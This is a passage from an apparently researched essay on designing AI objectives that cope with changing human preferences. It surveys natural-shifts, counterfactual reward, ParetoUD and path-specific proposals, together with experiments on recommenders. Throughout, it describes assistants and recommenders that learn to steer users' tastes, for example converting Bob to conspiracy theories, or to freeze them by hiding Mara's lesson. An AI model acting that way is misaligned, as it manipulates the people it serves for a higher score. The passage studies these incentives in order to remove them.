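$$U=\sum_i \alpha_i U_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i=1.$$

The probabilities in this calculation come from the present self alone. Pettigrew defends treating probabilities differently from preferences by imagining someone who decides for a group. The rest of the group can object if that person uses only their own tastes, but not if that person uses their own best estimate of the facts, informed by what everyone else believes, because everyone wants the estimate to be accurate.

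Mara's lesson shows what the weights do, with the same odds, ratings and ten evenings as before. Suppose also that at fifteen she longed to be a musician, and would have rated an evening of piano at 11 and an evening of chess at 1. The evenings are then worth these totals to each self, where the future self is whoever Mara turns out to be:

| Outcome | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
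| Ten evenings of chess | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten evenings of piano | 110 | 20 | 120 |

Hiding the lesson leads to chess for certain, while telling her about it gives each outcome an even chance. Different weights produce these expected scores:

| Weight on past / present / future | Hide the lesson | Tell her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0 / ½ / ½ | 100 | 85 |
| 0 / ⅕ / ⅘ | 100 | 100 |
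| 0 / 0 / 1 | 100 | 110 |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 70 | 76.7 |

The first row is a current-preference objective, and only a weight of 1 on Mara's present self reproduces its scores in every case. Moving that weight to her current self at each new decision gives the re-read snapshot, while keeping it on her first-day self gives the fixed snapshot.

Many other weights lead to the same choice, though. With weights $p$, $n$ and $f$ on the past, present and future selves, hiding the lesson gains $40n-50p-10f$ points. If the past self has no weight, hiding it pays off whenever the present self has more than a fifth of the total. Even an equal split between the present and future selves leaves a gain of 15 points, compared with 40 when the present self has all the weight. In this example, Mara's forgotten ambition counts five times as much against hiding the lesson as her future enjoyment does, if the past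 and future selves have equal weight.

Giving weight to past preferences also has a drawback, because it brings back the duty to keep paying for Venice. Pettigrew describes a woman called Blandine who wanted for years to be a musician in a band. She has completely given up that ambition and is committed to studying physics when, on the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. If her past preferences carry enough weight, she ought to join the band even though she no longer wants to.

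Pettigrew states and tries to answer a more technical objection, that the rule can recommend different options depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. For example, the recommendation might change if she divides "becomes a pianist" into several outcomes according to how well she plays.

### Whether the numbers share a scale

Like the real-time and final objectives, the weighted sum assumes that a person's different selves use the same scale. But a utility function represents one person's preferences just as well if we double all its numbers. Suppose we do this to the pianist's ratings, so that an evening of piano is worth 24 to her instead of 12. Her preferences haven't changed, but with equal weights on the present and future selves, the score for telling her about the lesson rises from 85 to 115, so the assistant switches from hiding it to mentioning it.

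Present-only scoring avoids the problem of combining preferences held at different times because it counts only one set of them. That doesn't show that the present self is entitled to decide.

Bykvist replies that people compare the strength of attitudes all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests a common reference point. Each self is indifferent to some things, so we can measure how strongly it favours its life by how much it prefers that life to one of them. Comparing two selves still requires comparing the sizes of their preferences, which is controversial. The diagonal rule gives a verdict without that comparison when one self would like its life and the other would dislike its own. This is enough to decide the marriage case, but not to determine whether Mara's 12 is really more than her 10.

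### Welfare when the economy shapes tastes

Economists usually judge a change by whether people get more of what they prefer. This method runs into trouble when tastes are endogenous, meaning they depend on the economic arrangements being judged. Von Weizsäcker (1971) made an early attempt to solve this problem in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) recalls that the first result covered only two goods and that many theorists thought it would fail for more. The later paper extends the result to any number of goods.

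The key assumption is that tastes adapt, in the sense that people rate their own situation more favourably against the alternatives than they would if they were living in one of those alternatives. Mara's tastes are adaptive, so it matters which of them judge the change:

| Change | By the tastes she has before | By the tastes she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From chess to piano | Worse, from 10 to 2 | Better, from 3 to 12 |
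| From piano to chess | Worse, from 12 to 3 | Better, from 2 to 10 |

Whether she would switch from the piano to chess or from chess to the piano, her initial tastes oppose the change and her final tastes approve of it. Neither set of tastes can therefore show which activity is better for her. Bykvist makes a similar point about a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life they chose. If the resulting preferences set the standard, each life is best only if the philosopher chooses it, which doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

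Von Weizsäcker denies that utilities under different tastes are comparable at all, and therefore judges the route instead of comparing the two ends. A person's tastes depend on a record $q$ of what they have consumed. If $x$ is consumption now, the record changes according to

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=Qx-\alpha q,$$

so that new consumption gradually replaces the old. A moment $t$ counts as an improvement if the person, judging by the tastes they have at $t$, finds their situation at least as good as it was just before. A path counts as improving if this holds all the way along and the last step is clearly upward.

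Someone who always preferred what they didn't have could follow such a path from chess to the piano and back, approving of every step. Adaptive tastes rule this out because they make people reluctant to move. Mara, who plays chess, would switch to the piano only if she also got something worth more than 8 points an evening. The main theorem shows that if tastes are adaptive, then under certain technical conditions a function $V$ ranks all situations, and $V(y)$ is greater than $V(x)$ exactly when an improving path leads from $x$ to $y$. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, adds that improving sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

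Elster and von Weizsäcker draw different lessons from the fable of the fox and the grapes. Elster sees people's tendency to adapt to what they have as a reason to distrust their preferences as a measure of welfare. In von Weizsäcker's economic theory, the same tendency makes a consistent measure of welfare possible.

The measure can miss preference freezing because it compares Mara's situation with the one just before, not with what she could have had, so hiding the lesson never registers as a loss. It also counts any outcome as progress if people approve of each step at the time. A jump straight into conspiracy theories would fail, because unconverted Bob rates them at −100, but a long series of slightly more extreme articles would pass if he welcomed each one when it arrived.

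The fundamental welfare theorems are the standard results on when competitive markets are efficient. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel argue that endogenous preferences damage these theorems less than some pioneers feared. But they think inefficiency becomes more worrying once economists recognise that people's activities also shape their preferences.

### When people ask to be held to what they want now

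People sometimes ask to be held to an earlier preference. Parfit explains that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often change the plan as a smaller one gets close because they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Someone who discounts at a constant rate never reverses in this way. A person who knows they tend to reverse could arrange in advance to make the smaller reward unavailable, as Alice does when she asks her assistant to refuse future orders for unhealthy food.

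Medicine has more serious examples. In an advance directive, people state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. Some people with recurring mental illness sign a Ulysses contract, which asks doctors to treat them during an episode even if they object.

Dementia makes advance directives hard to apply. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a woman with Alzheimer's disease who was evidently happy, and asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment should she develop the disease. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he argued that they should respect the refusal, because it expressed her view of her life as a whole and she could no longer form a new one. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the present patient has interests of her own, which her younger self may have failed to imagine.

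Self-binding differs from preference freezing in who starts it. Ulysses himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast after he learned what the Sirens' song would do to him, whereas Mara never asked anyone to keep her a chess player.

The two also restrict different things. The ropes stopped Ulysses from acting on his new desire, but he still heard the song and still wanted to go. An assistant that hides the lesson prevents the desire from forming, so there is never a later Mara who could complain. Self-binding can even help someone change. For example, Mara could pay for a year of piano lessons in advance so that she wouldn't give up when she got bored.

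The arrangement can also end. The crew untied Ulysses once the ship had passed the Sirens, and a patient who recovers can usually cancel the contract. Viganò (2023) argues in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* that prudence includes moral requirements towards one's future selves as well as one's present self. A permanent arrangement would be harder to reconcile with those requirements.

Pettigrew's example of Fernando tests these distinctions. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants this now, but he knows that by then he will prefer to leave the money to his children, and he can't reverse the decision. He would choose freely, knowing that his preference will change. But unlike Ulysses, he won't be under a spell when he objects, and his new preference may last for the rest of his life. On the present-aim theory, he has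 reason to sign now even though he will have reason to regret it later.

If Fernando signs, an assistant that sends the money to charity is doing what he asked. If it also keeps him away from his children so that he never comes to want anything else, it is freezing his preferences, which he did not ask it to do.

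## Objectives that let preferences change, and what each gives up

Scoring the future by a person's current preferences can reward a system for freezing those preferences, while scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment can reward it for steering them. Several proposals try to remove both incentives. Most compare the person with a hypothetical version of themselves who never dealt with the system, or who dealt with a more trustworthy one.

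### Scoring by the preferences a person would have had anyway

Carroll and colleagues define a natural-shifts objective, which scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\;r_t(\theta)\Big].$$

The system can't affect these probabilities, because they describe a world in which it takes no action. It therefore gains nothing by making the person easier to please. Unlike a fixed snapshot, the standard also changes over time if the person would have changed without the system.

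Under this objective, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts out unconverted. If he starts out converted, he would recover after one step of inaction, so unconverted Bob's ratings apply from the second step on. The best three-step plan is to show him conspiracy theories once more and then stop, for a total of $100+10+10=120$. But a system that replans before every step only ever carries out the first step of this plan. Bob is still converted each time it replans, so it keeps showing him conspiracy theories and he never recovers.

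Derek does badly under this objective. He would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so his assistant still pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

For Mara, the result depends on how she would have heard about the piano lesson. If only the assistant can tell her, she would have remained a chess player without it, so the scores are the same as under the fixed snapshot. Suppose instead that a poster in the hallway advertises the lesson, and that she will go unless the assistant takes the poster down. Without the assistant, she would have had an even chance of becoming a pianist who rates piano at 12 and chess at 3. The objective averages the ratings of the two possible Maras, so an evening of chess is worth 6.5 and an evening of piano is worth 7.

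| Scoring rule | Tell her / say nothing | Leave the poster up / take it down |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Natural shifts | 60 / 100 | 67.5 / 65 |
| Counterfactual reward function | 60 / 100 | 110 / 65 |

Under the natural-shifts objective, the system no longer gains by blocking a change that would have happened anyway, though only by a narrow margin in this example. It still gains by withholding something that only it could have provided.

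The last row uses a related design by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the counterfactual reward function. Their agent predicts which reward function would have been in force at each time if a fixed safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, had chosen its actions. It then maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state the agent really brings about and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function from the imagined history. The table assumes that the safe policy does nothing. It also assumes that the assistant can tell whether this particular Mara would have become a pianist, instead of averaging over both possibilities. Taking the poster down then loses 45 points instead of 2.5, because the assistant knows when it is depriving a would-be pianist of her piano.

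Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state in Claim 5 that such an agent can have only one instrumental goal for its actual reward function, which is to make that function more informative about the imagined one. The claim needs the same three assumptions as Claim 2, and one of them, privacy, again doesn't hold for people. An assistant could still gain by changing what someone wants in order to change what they do, as Charlie's assistant does.

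The safe policy can involve taking action. In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would correct its reward function if it followed this policy, so it collects diamonds without visiting the user. If the safe policy had been to stand still, the predicted reward function would have stayed wrong and the agent would have collected rocks.

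Similarly, a designer could choose a safe policy that tells Mara about every free lesson it finds. Telling her would then score 110, and hiding the lesson would score 65. This choice removes the incentive to freeze her preferences, but only because the designer has already decided what a good assistant tells people.

Both designs can also judge outcomes by preferences a person would have had but doesn't. Suppose the safe policy is to say nothing, but the assistant mentions the lesson anyway and Mara becomes a pianist. The assistant still scores her evenings by the preferences of the chess player she would otherwise have been, so it can raise its score by turning her back into one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the agent may ignore a real update if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

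### Allowing no influence on preferences

Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, but considers only policies under which those preferences develop as they would under inaction:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

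The constraint rules out converting Bob and pushing Derek into poetry. It also prevents Mara's assistant from taking the poster down. If she becomes a pianist, the assistant scores her evenings as a pianist would. It therefore gains nothing by changing the odds that she becomes one, whether by steering her or by freezing her preferences.

The drawback is that the assistant isn't allowed to tell Mara about a lesson she wouldn't otherwise have heard of, because she might then become a pianist. A language tutor or a therapy chatbot would have the same problem. Even arranging a chess match could break the constraint if a good match deepened her love of chess. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy the objective recommends is to do nothing.

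The constraint also controls only Mara's overall chance of becoming a pianist. Suppose a neighbour tosses a coin and tells Mara about the lesson if it lands heads. The assistant could stop the neighbour from telling her after heads, and tell her itself after tails. Her overall chance would be the same, so the constraint would let the assistant have her hear about the lesson after whichever result gives it a higher score.

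### Giving every possible self a veto

The real-time objective can favour a change that every version of a person opposes. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence turns this person into someone who rates the same two actions at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone. But over two steps, the real-time objective gives influencing the person and then stopping a score of $0+25$, and leaving them alone only $5+5$.

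Their alternative, ParetoUD, never makes this recommendation. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ when the preferences of state $\theta$ score every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

ParetoUD chooses among the policies that pass this test, and picks one that none of the others improves on for one self without making another self worse off. It compares policies only within each self's own ratings, so the selves don't need to share a scale.

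Carroll and colleagues illustrate ParetoUD with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves think staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career. It doesn't determine which one, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods from voting theory might help choose fairly.

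Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy theories and Derek's disagree about poetry, so ParetoUD leaves both men alone. Mara's two selves give these totals over ten evenings:

| What happens | Chess-playing Mara | Pianist Mara |
|---|---|---|
| She never hears about the lesson | 100 | 30 |
| She hears about it and goes | 60 | 75 |

If the assistant is the only one who could tell her about the lesson, she takes up chess when it does nothing, and the chess player vetoes mentioning the lesson. If the poster is up, she goes to the lesson when the assistant does nothing, and the pianist vetoes taking the poster down. The assistant may not interfere in either case, so ParetoUD protects whatever would have happened without the assistant.

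ParetoUD permits some steering. Carroll and colleagues say it allows a policy that frightens Charlie into aiming to drink three units of water. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. An anxious Charlie rates his life lower whichever policy he is rating, so his anxiety never counts against the policy that causes it.

The veto also extends to selves that only manipulation could produce. If a recommender could turn a moderate user into a fanatic, the fanatic could veto plans for the moderate, even if the recommender never made the change.

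Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD will often recommend inaction in practice, because inaction always passes the test and few other policies may. Taylor's case shows that the rule can sometimes recommend action. But people who use an assistant for years could reach many different states of mind, and each additional state can rule out more policies.

The designer also needs a reward function for every one of those states. Carroll and colleagues sketch how to learn these functions from many people. Developers would treat people in the same cognitive state as having the same reward function, and would learn from records of past interactions how people move between states. This assumes that people in the same state respond to the system in the same way. The method can't cover states that nobody in the data has reached, including any that a new system might be the first to produce.

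### Leaving preferences out of the calculation

The natural-shifts objective uses hypothetical preferences to score what happens but predicts what the real person will do. This is why it can still reward an assistant for hiding Mara's lesson. Farquhar and colleagues use the hypothetical preferences in the prediction as well. Their path-specific objective works as follows:

1. The designer divides the world into a delicate part $Z$, such as a person's preferences, and everything else, $S$.
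2. The designer chooses a default action $\bar a$ and forecasts how $Z$ would develop after it. This forecast is $Z_{\bar a}$.
3. For each action $a$ it might take, the system simulates how $S$ would develop. Wherever $Z$ would affect an event or the score, the simulation uses $Z_{\bar a}$, whatever $a$ would really have done to $Z$.
4. The system takes the action with the best simulated score.

If $\mathcal U(a,Z)$ is the total score from taking action $a$ while the delicate part develops as $Z$, the system maximises the expected value of

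$$\mathcal U(a,Z_{\bar a}).$$

Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why designers might struggle to specify a reward for a delicate part of the world. There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values, as with political views, or the designer may not trust anyone to write one down. The law may forbid rewarding certain outcomes, as when an agent could profit by manipulating a market price.

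The method extends the idea behind TI-ignoring planning. A TI-ignoring assistant ignores how a change in Mara's preferences would alter its own later actions, and a path-specific assistant also ignores how a change it caused would alter Mara's later actions. If it holds her preferences at their present values, the simulated Mara plays chess every evening whether or not she hears about the lesson, so telling her about it and hiding it both score 100.

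This removes both the incentive to steer and the incentive to freeze. Both depend on a path from the assistant's action through Mara's preferences to the score, and the simulation removes the first arrow in that path. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in the resulting diagram the system has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate part. Unlike the natural-shifts objective, this method doesn't need the preferences to be private.

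The assistant can still respond to changes that it doesn't deliberately cause. In their ice-cream example, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a path-specific agent that took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then used the short path, which was now clear. On a separate score that subtracted 11 points for each push, this agent averaged 0.9, while an ordinary agent that deliberately pushed the person scored −1. Similarly, an assistant that held Mara's preferences fixed at their latest reading would start to plan piano evenings once she had become a pianist.

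An assistant with no incentive to influence a person's preferences won't necessarily do what is best for that person. Mara's assistant is indifferent to whether she hears about the lesson, so something as trivial as the effort of sending a message could decide whether it tells her. If Bob is unconverted, the assistant leaves him alone. Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry, because the poetry itself raises its score and his later misery is a side effect.

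Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the forecast $Z_{\bar a}$. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate part tends to change on its own, or assume it stays at a recorded value. The forecast must not depend on the action the system is considering, because that would restore the incentive.

A designer can't measure such an objective over more than one time step through experiments alone, because that would require observing what happens when Mara hears about the lesson but behaves as though she hadn't. A simulator can produce this combination, but its results are only as accurate as its model of her.

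#### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network chose articles and earned 1 point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best, which rewarded networks for making users more predictable.

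The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may build loyalty by serving people well. They then changed the score used for selection to exclude any gain from changing users' interests. One version held the interests at their starting values, another forecast how they would drift under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user would slowly come to like their favourite topic even more.

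Across 2,000 steps and 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, and the random-recommendation version did slightly better. All three had little effect on loyalty and added less than 15% to the training time.

An earlier remedy did worse in the long run. It moved the networks between groups of users at every step, so that a network wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but later it made the recommendations more accurate, so users saw more of what they already liked and their interests drifted further.

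Some drift remained as a side effect. The researchers assumed that seeing a topic always makes people more interested in it, so the experiment can't show how strongly real users would drift.

### Why Bob and Diana need different answers

The natural-shifts objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all protect unconverted Bob. Under all three, Diana's AI trainer also leaves her on the couch, because her case has the same states, actions, ratings and transitions as Bob's.

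Carroll and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Suppose one system may serve either Bob, whom it should leave alone, or Diana, whom it should nudge. If its rule depends only on the mathematical structure of the problem, it must get one of the two cases wrong.

A fuller model could tell the two cases apart by including Diana's health and Bob's false beliefs, if designers managed to collect such facts. But Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning could easily produce similar numbers for both people, especially since different people's ratings may not share a scale.

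The argument applies only to rules that ignore what the states and actions stand for. A rule that treats exercise and conspiracy theories differently could get both cases right. Carroll and colleagues make the broader claim that any scoring rule would get one of them wrong, though they acknowledge that a designer can write a rule that makes this distinction for simple examples. This would be much harder for a social media platform, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, because someone would have to decide which of these influences are acceptable.

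Someone who thinks that the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes also has no reason to accept the argument, because on that view the three objectives get both cases right. But assistants that follow this view can't help people through changes that they resist at first and are later glad of.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and they propose to govern that influence instead of trying to satisfy a snapshot. Their approach, constructive alignment, adds people's beliefs and the design of the interaction to the model:

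$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the world, $\theta_t$ the person's layered preferences and $b_t$ their beliefs. The system chooses the action $a_t$. Designers and institutions decide $m_t$, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for feedback. Keeping $a_t$ and $m_t$ separate helps show whether a change in someone's preferences came from what the system had learned to do or from the interface around it.

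The system chooses the policy it estimates will give the person the greatest well-being over the whole interaction, but it can choose only from policies that meet constraints on how it may change the person. These constraints include the limits described earlier on inner conflict, later dissatisfaction, influence and false belief.

Because the model includes beliefs, it can treat Bob and Diana differently. Showing Bob conspiracy theories makes his beliefs less accurate, which breaks the rule on epistemic integrity, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. Derek has no false beliefs to correct, but a policy that leaves him a miserable poet could fail the test of reflective endorsement, because he might reject the outcome at the end. Mara is less well protected, because most of the constraints would still let her assistant hide the lesson.

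The limit on influence distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's only if the designer gives them different baselines. Suppose 0 represents an unchanged person and 1 a changed person. With inaction as the baseline, the total influence over three steps is $0+1+1=2$ for both Bob and Diana. A limit below 2 forbids both policies, and a higher limit allows both. If Diana's baseline is instead a human trainer who would also have nudged her, her total falls to 0.

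The formula for this limit also misses some influence, because it compares only the average preferences under the two policies. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to move a centrist (0) to either political extreme (−1 or +1). The average stays at 0, so the recommender appears to have had no influence. Comparing the full distribution of preferences would fix this.

Within the constraints, the system may still gain by making someone easier to please or by keeping them as they are, depending on how it estimates well-being. Constructive alignment therefore limits steering and freezing but doesn't remove the reward for either.

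Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch. To use it as an objective, a developer would need a way to represent the layers of preference, measures of conflict and regret, a number for each limit, and a baseline. The developer would also need a model, learned from data, of how interactions change people, although nobody can observe preferences or beliefs directly. The requirement to preserve people's options when the system is uncertain has no formula yet. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the demands should grow with a system's influence, so a system with little lasting effect on its users could use a simpler method.

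### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change begins with how a change came about, which the scoring rules leave out. Carroll and colleagues cite Ammann on how hard it is to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and designed ParetoUD partly to avoid having to do so.

The distinction could become an objective if someone supplied a reliable test. One possible rule would score each moment by the latest preferences that the person had reached legitimately. If $\lambda_t$ is that state of mind, the system would maximise

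$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\lambda_t)\Big].$$

Suppose Bob's conversion fails the test but Diana's response to a nudge passes. Converting Bob then scores −300 over three steps, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Nudging Diana scores 100, compared with 30 for leaving her on the couch. If Mara's piano lesson also passes, telling her about it scores 110 and hiding it scores 100.

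Despite these attractive results, the rule still rewards both steering and freezing. The assistant would score higher by promoting any legitimate change that made Mara easier to please. And if the lesson would turn her into a pianist who rated an evening of piano at only 8, telling her about it would score $0.5\cdot100+0.5\cdot80=90$, so the assistant would again score higher by hiding the lesson.

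The designer would therefore also need a separate ban on preventing legitimate changes. To enforce it, the test would have to cover silence as well as action, with a way to determine which of the things an assistant could mention are wrong to leave out. The test would also have to rely on what the system can observe. A record of messages and clicks might show that Diana started to exercise after ten nudges, but not whether the nudges persuaded her or wore her down.

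## What experiments and simulations show

The case against scoring the future by present preferences rests mostly on worked examples with invented numbers, but researchers have tested some steps in the argument. They have measured how often people change their answers, whether recommenders learn to steer simulated users, and whether assistants adapt when a user's preferences change.

### How often people change their answers

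If people's preferences hardly changed, it wouldn't matter much which day's preferences a system used. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a test of whether they do change over a period of up to two weeks. Participants imagined that only one kidney was available and chose which of two patients should receive it. Eight features described each patient, such as the number of children they supported and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions.

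On average, 6% to 20% of people's answers differed from their usual answer, depending on the question. Answers were most stable on the easy questions, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Some of the changes happened within a single session, so they probably weren't changes of moral view. To look for slower change, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

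The researchers also trained AI models to predict the choices. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent group. For a version of the older language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 percentage points. These gaps could appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because erratic answers are hard to predict even when the underlying view stays the same. Networks trained on a single session give better evidence of change. For the least consistent group, these networks made more errors the further ahead they had to predict, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

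The choices alone couldn't show why people changed. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. This uncertainty is a problem for both kinds of snapshot. A fixed one may preserve a careless answer from the first day, while a re-read one may record every slip as a new preference. Two weeks of hypothetical choices also provide little evidence about changes as large as Mara's or Derek's.

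### Recommenders that learn to steer

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender trained for long-term engagement would change the tastes of simulated users. Tastes and items were directions on a circle, and users engaged more with items whose directions were closer to their tastes. Most users started near 130°. At each step, the recommender offered a mix of items, the user picked one, and the user's taste shifted towards directions expected to make similar feeds more engaging in future.

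Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, especially near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers built in this difference to create an incentive for steering users.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also tested a way to estimate them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded ten-step sequences. The network estimated a user's taste from past feeds and choices, then used that estimate to predict the next choice. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, they had the network simulate a choice, added it to the history and repeated the process. The network's estimates of users' tastes were almost as accurate as estimates calculated from the simulation's true rules for how tastes change. The method requires the designer to know, at least roughly, how tastes lead to choices.

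The researchers then trained one recommender to plan a single step ahead and another to plan over a long horizon. The long-horizon recommender drove users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The one-step recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly. These are the average total scores:

| Tastes used to score the chosen items | One-step | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
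|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row corresponds to the real-time objective and the second to the fixed snapshot. Long-horizon training raised the first score and lowered the second, as expected from steering. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a steering strategy when one is available, but not how often real users offer such an opportunity.

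The recommender in the last column had an objective that weighted all three rows equally, so a third of it was a fixed snapshot and another third resembled the natural-shifts objective, with random recommendations in place of inaction. This recommender got somewhat less engagement but served users much better, judged by their initial tastes. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommenders on users simulated by the neural network. In that case, the penalised recommender scored 5.61 by users' true initial tastes, and the unpenalised one scored −1.24.

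Carroll and colleagues warned that a recommender trained only to stay close to users' starting tastes would act to keep those tastes the same, but they didn't train one. The 6.21 in the table doesn't show whether the penalised recommender did this, because a recommender can raise that score either by serving old tastes well or by preventing new ones. Farquhar and colleagues' simulation doesn't test the warning either, because their redesigned recommender had no incentive to freeze tastes.

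Language models can influence people more directly than a feed can. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. These results show that language models can change people's minds, but not whether a model would learn to do so because it raised the model's score.

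### Assistants that pull people towards their old values

The same paper contains a simulation of what could happen to a whole population if personal assistants drew people back towards the values they used to hold. Each person has values $V$, and their assistant keeps a record of those values, $M$. A third quantity, $E$, stands for the values that would serve people best in current social conditions. At every step the record moves part of the way towards the person:

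$$M(t+1)=(1-\lambda)M(t)+\lambda V(t).$$

The person's values change by

$$\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),$$

plus the influence of friends and small random changes. Here $\lambda$ is how fast the record updates and $w$ is how fast people learn from their surroundings. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards the record.

Suppose that conditions change at a constant speed and friends have no influence. The person's values then settle into trailing behind $E$ by

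$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps. With the paper's default values, $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$ and $w=0.05$, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant exerts no pull. If the record updates five times more slowly, the lag grows to 120 steps. A fixed snapshot corresponds to $\lambda=0$, where the lag never settles. By the same equations, the person's values would then move at only a third of the speed of $E$ and fall further and further behind.

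Simulations with 1,000 people and their assistants gave similar results. A stronger pull left people worse adapted to their surroundings and slowed their recovery from sudden social change. After one severe shock, people with weak assistants ($\alpha=0.1$) recovered quickly, while people with strong ones ($\alpha=0.5$) stayed badly adapted. This second group also kept using their assistants, because use in this model depends on how well the assistant's record matches the person, and the two still matched even though both were out of date.

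The harm can spread if social institutions follow people's values. When institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from their surroundings, the assistants' pull, with the default settings, slows social change from a half to a third of the speed that outside conditions would produce.

The paper also tests a remedy that weakens the pull and updates the record faster whenever people fall behind. Both parts matter, because when the researchers weakened only the pull, the outdated record later drew people back. But the remedy depends on the distance between $V$ and $E$, so using it in a real assistant would require knowing which values suited the new conditions.

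The simulation's equations build in the pull that holds people back. The assistants neither choose it nor gain from it. The simulation therefore shows what preference freezing might do to a society, but it doesn't test whether a current-preference objective would cause that freezing. It also defines $E$ as best for people, so falling behind always counts as a loss, although the paper accepts that resisting social pressure is sometimes morally necessary.

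### Many users and one model

A population could also get stuck because everyone consults the same AI system, which learns from what they tell it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this as a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they and others told it. Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight the AI gives each person's view and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the AI's. If

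$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1,$$

the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

They also ran a simulation in which a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions about a controversial topic. Another copy of the model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the scale, even where opinions had started balanced. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result depends partly on that instruction.

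Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downward at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model.

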